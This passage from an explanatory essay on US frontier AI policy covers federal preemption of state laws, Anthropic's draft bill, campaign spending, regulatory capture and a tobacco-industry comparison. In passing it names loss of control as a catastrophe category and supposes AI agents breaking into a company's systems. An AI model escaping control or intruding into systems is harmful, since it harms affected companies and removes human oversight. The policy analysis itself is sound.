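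Floor preemption therefore solves only part of the problem for a company that wants a single rulebook. It would benefit the public by letting states respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Under the original clause, California could not make companies admit the state-licensed verifiers that its agencies proposed in November. It could perhaps still adopt the shutdown orders those agencies proposed, which are not among the three subjects, though a company would probably argue that the federal emergency power preempts them.

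Developers have taken clearer positions on preemption in general than on this bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the White House for some form of preemption in 2025, though OpenAI has since backed similar state laws. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

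### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published details of a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and privately shown to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that it wrote the draft. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

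The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would assess each developer periodically and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. In California that month, Anthropic was proposing that a state fund pay evaluators instead.

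The draft would also override state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. The two texts differ more on how the government could stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Sources of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
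| Who can halt a model? | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When does a court review the decision? | Usually after a final order; a provisional one can last 45 days | Before the model stops |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with the department |

Mother Jones criticised the threshold because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic took the figures from California law. Such thresholds miss incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody and caused well under $1 billion in damage.

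Safety advocates had other complaints. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and made emergency shutdowns harder, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. He was also surprised that evaluators would need no licence, since they might compete for business by offering the least demanding audits. But he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, and thought it gave evaluators better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did.

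Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, believed that the draft would leave people less protected than existing law. His comments appear with Bullock's in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. On Calvin's reading, the draft would stop states from suspending a dangerous model, and federal officials seeking a suspension would have to prove to a judge that no alternative would prevent an imminent catastrophe. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the draft would not tell the judge to consider its benefits.

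The best defence of Anthropic's approach is that a government can abuse a power to stop models. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so it has good reason to want a judge involved. But courts can act quickly, as they do with temporary restraining orders, and the bill could have combined prior approval with an easier standard of proof. Distrust of federal officials is also a poor reason to take the same power away from states.

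Anthropic's preemption clause was hardest to reconcile with the condition the company had set for preemption in June. Critics including Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on 18 October in a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the draft as a translation of the June proposals for discussion, and not everything Anthropic wanted. He defended narrow preemption by comparing it with nuclear safety, where federal law also displaces state rules. But a federal commission licenses each nuclear reactor before it can operate, which is a far stricter regime than Anthropic's draft. Cimino also argued that some members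 of Congress would vote for an AI law only if it restrained regulation somewhere.

He agreed to revise the preemption language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down its models. Anthropic would also reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. The blogger thezvi was not satisfied. He thought that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it will accept, and that Anthropic had offered a compromise just as political support for stricter rules was growing.

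David Sacks, by contrast, argued that the draft's lower threshold for counting a model as "frontier" could bring in much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Anthropic's June framework did set a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, than the state laws. But it applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes. If the draft kept those limits, it would have affected few startups.

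### Money in the midterm elections

Companies and executives on both sides of the preemption dispute also funded election campaigns in 2026. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits that pay for political work often don't have to name their donors.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants a single national framework for AI, raised more than $140 million. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI, and the network does not always share the company's positions.

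Meta set up committees of its own, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. The company put $65 million into them and other political work on AI but later took back $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that thezvi quotes. Meta's reasons are unclear. It may have found fewer races worth entering or concluded that the spending was hurting its reputation.

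Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state rules unless there are strong federal ones. The nonprofit works with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic's gift was about a seventh of the total that Leading the Future raised.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, soon after he entered the race for Jerrold Nadler's open House seat in Manhattan. Some of its advertisements attacked his earlier work at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, rather than his AI bill. This is common in campaign advertising, where a donor's reason for opposing a candidate may not be the argument most likely to persuade voters. A super PAC connected to Public First Action spent $450,000 supporting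 Bores.

The Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 had several well-known candidates, and voters had many reasons to prefer one over another, so the result can't show how much either side's advertising achieved. Anthropic's money did not secure Bores's agreement, since he was among the harshest critics of the company's draft bill four months after the primary.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the AI safety bill HB 286, ran for the state senate after the White House helped to stop the bill. He defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The bill did not prevent him from winning, but the margin alone doesn't show whether it helped him.

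### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

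None of this shows that AI money decided the elections. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Leading the Future and Public First Action each supported candidates from both parties. Super PACs may also back candidates who are already likely to win, because donors prefer not to waste money.

The results change the prospects for preemption. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, unless both chambers pass it first. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Politico has since reported that Trahan may go ahead without him because he has not agreed to her changes (Lau et al.). Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models.

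A Democratic majority can't enact that version alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it, and President Trump could still veto it. Republicans can no longer pass broad preemption without Democratic votes. Until the two parties agree, the state laws remain in force, and the administration can oppose them only through the courts, grant conditions and persuasion.

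## When opposition is legitimate, and what the lack of a binding treaty changes

The First Amendment protects the right of individuals, companies, and trade associations to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had campaigned against the trucking industry through groups that appeared to be independent. The Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but held that antitrust law did not forbid a campaign to influence legislation. A company's opposition is legitimate if people who disagree with the company still have reason to accept the way it tried to win. The law permits so much that opposition can be legal without meeting that standard.

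### Reasons to let developers object

A company can also sue the government for exceeding its powers, and not always to escape a safety rule. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* discusses one example, the preliminary injunction that Anthropic won against the Defense Department in March 2026. The injunction protected Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the use of its model. If AI companies couldn't sue the government, officials could have punished Anthropic for those limits without justifying themselves to a judge.

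Developers also understand their products better than officials do. Early proposals often classed a model as frontier if its initial training used more than a set amount of computing power. Ball points out that many of these thresholds would have missed "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but get much of their ability from a later stage of training. An engineer at a developer could have warned legislators of this. California, New York and Illinois later passed laws that count the computing power used in both stages.

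A well-meant rule can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model with a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts it to a particular field. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and the creator then decides how safe and how capable to make the system. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the product less safe than having no standard. One possible reason is that the creator does less safety work because it expects the specialist to do more. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance.

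These results come from assumptions about how companies behave, not from observation, but they are still a reason to doubt Google's 2025 argument that responsibility for misuse should usually fall on the companies that deploy a model. The possibility that a rule will backfire doesn't always support the case of the developer objecting to it.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a more general case for restraint. He argues that since the printing press, legislators have reacted to new technologies with alarm and then hasty laws, which go out of date and protect established companies from competitors. He would rather rely on general laws about fraud, negligence and contracts, which judges can adapt case by case. That works well when harms are common enough for courts to learn from and small enough for a company to pay for, but a catastrophe may meet neither condition.

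### One regulator or several private ones

Ball doesn't want to leave frontier AI to the courts, because judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrived. He also doesn't want a single government regulator, which he fears would become a chokepoint. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose income AI threatens, could lobby it for protection, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Ball accepts that these groups can legitimately argue for their interests, but he thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency.

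He also expects Congress to underfund a regulator. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had to work with outdated computer systems, even though both parties support the controls.

Ball's alternative is his opt-in scheme, in which several private bodies, licensed by the government, would certify developers. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over customers' misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Each body would audit its developers once a year. To discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body, Ball would let the government revoke the licence of any body it found negligent, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection.

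Revoking a private regulator's licence may be too severe a penalty to use. If a regulator certified four developers and ignored violations by one of them, revoking its licence would expose the other three to lawsuits over conduct they may not have known about. Officials might hesitate, and developers might count on that. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of this kind of regulatory market, warns that not all incentives would attract high-quality regulators and that some would harm the market.

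Ball's fear of a chokepoint is most convincing for an agency with broad power over how people use AI. An agency that dealt only with catastrophic risk would give lawyers and doctors much less to lobby for. His own plan also needs a competent public commission to license and investigate the private bodies, so it would reduce the government's task without removing it.

### How an industry captures its regulator

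Ball and Dickinson both draw on the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic work on regulatory capture. Dickinson quotes its conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Later economists usually explain this by a difference in stakes. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs 100 million people $10 each. The public loses $1 billion, twice what the companies gain. But each company can afford a team of lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting over $10.

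Stigler tested his theory on American states' truck weight limits and occupational licensing, and found patterns that broadly fitted it. Such comparisons can show that rules tend to match the interests of powerful groups, but not how those groups secured them. Stigler was mainly explaining why industries want regulation, such as licences that keep competitors out. His theory therefore supports David Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic, which asks for rules, at least as well as it supports suspicion of Meta, which resists them.

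Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a wider definition of capture, in which industry makes a regulatory system put private welfare above public welfare. Under this definition, weak or absent regulation can be a result of capture. They interviewed 17 experts and counted how many named each route by which AI companies influence US policy.

| Route | Experts who named it | What it involves |
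|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems officials work on |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

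The counts show what these experts worried about, not how often companies use a route or whether it changes the rules. A different 17 people might have given different answers. It is still notable that agenda-setting came first, because it can happen before there is a bill or a proposed rule, when outsiders have few documents to examine. Wei and colleagues call industry participation an important part of policymaking, and recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stricter transparency and ethics requirements.

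For a later study, researchers classified 100 news articles published between 2023 and 2025 around the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, according to AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* says they used 27 such patterns and found techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

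The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common narratives. It is a questionable sign of capture, since many people sincerely believe it and may be right about a particular rule. Journalists also tend to write about conflict. The 249 cases therefore can't show how common capture is, or whether any of them changed a law.

### Waiting for evidence, and offering safety instead of law

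*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines the argument that governments should wait for better evidence before they regulate. It distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what a developer may do with its systems, from *process* rules, which govern how the developer works and mostly require documentation and reporting. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban on releasing some kind of model, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to report incidents, because the reports would supply the evidence.

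Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that governments could adopt. In February 2025 the US federal government had only one fully in place, an AI safety institute. California's SB 53 has since added several at state level, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They call the downside of requiring developers to register large models practically negligible. That is fair for registration, but other process rules can burden developers more. For example, a developer might have to reveal trade secrets if California demanded a full inventory of training data under AB 2013.

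The paper argues from historical examples and doesn't measure how often companies demand more evidence or how long those demands delay a law. It compares a call for caution about SB 1047 with statements about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990. The statements are strikingly similar, but an honest scientist might use the same words about a weak finding. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that supporters of evidence-based AI policy are a varied group. The industries differ too, since tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas several heads of AI companies say publicly that theirs could be catastrophic.

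Their most specific criticism concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence for the most committal policies. It didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to technology companies, including one who was a vice president at Meta. The article later disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what they were. Its arguments might be sound, but legislators can't take its authors' interests into account without knowing about them.

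Companies can also use safety work as an argument against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) starts from a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003, when file-sharing services were designing their software to get around copyright law. A company can design its technology so that an existing law doesn't apply, or it can try to change the law. The paper lists six technologies and practices that can serve one of these purposes as well as their stated one. For instance, a company that trains a model on synthetic data may protect people's privacy and also avoid asking for their consent.

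For frontier AI, their most important example is testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety frameworks but too immature for binding law. Research on better tests then makes the frameworks more credible while legislators wait. Both descriptions can be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable to decide whether the company should be fined. But a company that makes both claims should say what would make a test ready for use in law, because otherwise it can repeat the argument indefinitely.

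Yew and Judge can't show why a company adopted a technique, and they don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people. One of their examples is also more complicated than their catalogue suggests. They quote Dario Amodei's warning, during the debate over SB 1047, against legislating too prescriptively while the science was new. Amodei later told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so his argument led to changes in binding legislation, not just to delay.

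### What the missing treaty changes

No treaty in force sets common limits for frontier AI, but this does not leave developers free to follow their own judgement until states agree on a rule. Treaties mostly bind states, and a company's duties come from domestic law whether or not a treaty is in force. A developer covered by SB 53 must obey it whatever China or France decides. Where no statute covers a danger, the developer has to use its own judgement, but general duties such as those in negligence law still apply.

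The argument about rivals is stronger when applied to voluntary restraint. A company has less reason to pause alone if nobody can assure it that its rivals will pause too, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. This is a reason to ask for a common rule, but it doesn't justify resisting existing rules.

National law keeps its full legal authority without a treaty. A state can regulate the companies on its territory and the products on its market, and the EU applies the AI Act to foreign developers that sell there. However, Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, point out that AI operates on a global scale that fits poorly with regulation by individual nations.

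The lack of a binding treaty matters more for some rules than for others. A state can enforce a duty to publish a safety framework alone, but it can't stop dangerous models from existing if developers abroad keep training them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while only a few are needed to run the finished model. Once such a model exists, other states may have no way to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that lasting restraint requires international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but his point about verification applies to milder limits too.

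Ball accepts that AI may one day require a global agreement, but in 2025 he saw no path to one. He thinks each country has the right to decide how it uses AI, short of catastrophic harm, and he doubts anyone could enforce that limit without worldwide surveillance. He would start with domestic rules that other countries could copy.

Without a common rule, developers can also play governments off against each other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Sam Altman's statement in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days Altman said the company had no plans to leave. A company gains little by moving its office if the law applies wherever it sells its product. Withholding the product puts more pressure on a government, but the company loses sales.

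A developer that had to spend $50 million a year to comply with a country's rules would probably comply if it made a profit of $2 billion there, and leave if it made $20 million. A large market like the EU can therefore safely refuse to give in to most threats to leave, while a small country often can't. A treaty would help small countries most, because a developer that refused to follow the common rule would have to leave every member's market at once. It would have less effect on developers that could train their models, and earn enough money, in countries outside it.

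A warning that a company may leave is fair if it is true, since legislators need to know a rule's consequences, but manipulative if the company has no intention of leaving.

### The race with China

Rivalry with China is a more common argument than the threat to leave. The argument is that China will get ahead if the United States regulates AI and China doesn't. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google said in its own submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes the three assumptions behind it.

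The first is that a technological lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that regulation slows innovation substantially. He answers this mostly with research into environmental rules, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness and some cases where a rule encouraged innovation. The third is that a country is safer if it races ahead without safeguards. Abiri argues that an unregulated race makes cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier for everyone, including the rival, and could end with systems that nobody controls.

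His evidence on the first assumption is the most direct, although the comparison ended in early 2025 and a small gap in test scores can hide a larger gap in the number of chips available to run models. If capabilities do spread that fast, American rules also can't keep dangerous ones from others for long. The evidence on innovation is weaker because pollution standards rarely delay products in a field that changes every few months. Ball thinks that every month matters in AI and that a single bad court ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month.

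The rivalry argument is stronger against some rules than others. A licensing system that held up every new model for six months could matter in a close race, but a duty to report an incident within 72 hours would not. A developer that cites competition with China should be able to estimate how much a particular rule would delay it. Someone could also accept the whole account of the rivalry and still conclude, as Barnett does, that if no state can safely slow down alone, states need a way to verify that they are all slowing down.

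### Who else can go to court

People who think the rules are too weak can write to legislators, comment on proposals, sit on some standards committees or sue. On 12 November 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies, warning of catastrophic risks, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups wanted a court to halt further development, a limit that no legislature had enacted, whereas xAI had asked courts to block a rule.

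Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about whether anyone could sue over an existential threat before disaster struck. The main difficulty is standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff in federal court must show that a concrete injury has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared government surveillance lacked standing because they couldn't show that the surveillance was certainly about to affect them.

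A possible catastrophe that would affect everyone at an unknown date fits these requirements badly. The lack of a binding treaty makes the third harder to meet, since an order against five companies would leave developers in other countries free to continue. But a plaintiff doesn't always have to show that a ruling would remove the whole risk. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though other countries would go on emitting them. However, Massachusetts was already losing coastline, and the court gave its claim extra weight because it was a state.

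California's state courts don't have to follow the federal test, but a private plaintiff under the state's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. If AI agents have broken into a company's systems, that company could meet either standard more easily than an advocacy group could. The company might win compensation or an order to secure the agents, which is much less than a halt to new models.

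Rules on legal standing are useful, because without them anyone could ask a judge to decide national policy. But they also favour regulated companies. A company that must obey a rule can usually show that the rule injures it, as xAI did in California, while the people the rule is meant to protect can rarely prove in advance that its weakness will injure them. Courts are therefore much more open to complaints that a safety rule is too strict than that it is too weak, so critics of AI companies depend more on access to legislators and agencies.

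### Six tests, applied to tobacco

Four tests can help judge whether a company is contesting a rule legitimately, and the studies of capture suggest two of them. Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency and better access for civil society, and Casper and colleagues object to hidden interests and to companies demanding evidence when they hold much of it themselves. The other two tests, on compliance and acceptance, don't come from the studies. They are included because a company that disobeys a rule while disputing it exempts itself without anyone else's agreement.

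| Test | What it requires of the company | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Ask for the same things in public as in private | The studies |
| Disclosed interest | Reveal which experts, researchers and campaign groups it pays | The studies |
| Evidence | Share what it knows, including unfavourable findings, and say what would change its mind | The studies; the last part is new |
| Compliance while contesting | Obey the rule unless a court or regulator suspends it | New |
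| Acceptance of the outcome | Obey the final decision, and seek to reverse it only by lawful and open means | New |
| Access for opponents | Leave critics free to take part, and don't retaliate against them | The studies |

These six tests assess a company's conduct, not whether it is right about the rule.

The American cigarette companies' campaign against health warnings is a useful test of when opposition is legitimate. In January 1954 the companies promised in hundreds of newspapers to cooperate with public health authorities and support research on smoking. Ten years later the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could kill. The companies turned to Congress, which in 1965 required a milder warning, on packs only, and temporarily barred regulators from requiring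 warnings in advertisements.

The tobacco industry argued some of its case openly, at public hearings. In testimony that Casper and colleagues quote, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". But the companies hid much of their work, and they clearly fail the test of disclosed interest. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal judge found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, partly by using lawyers to direct money to research that would help them.

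They also fail on evidence. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, the American subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT), wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive, but the industry denied this in public for decades afterwards. S. J. Green, a former BAT head of research who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since some demands for proof are sincere, but Green knew how his own company had used them.

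The companies complied and printed the warning that Congress required. They also accepted the outcome, which was easy because they had won most of what they wanted. A harder test came in 2006, when a judge ordered them to publish corrections. The companies were entitled to appeal, but appeals and disputes over the wording meant that smokers waited until 2017 for the first corrections. Doctors and health officials could testify in 1965, but they had to argue without seeing the companies' internal research.

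The companies would have done much better on these tests in 1965. They were visibly complying with the law and taking part in public hearings, and most of the damaging documents came out only in the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits. Outsiders can apply the tests of disclosed interest and evidence in time only if a court or a reporting law can make a company hand over documents during its campaign.
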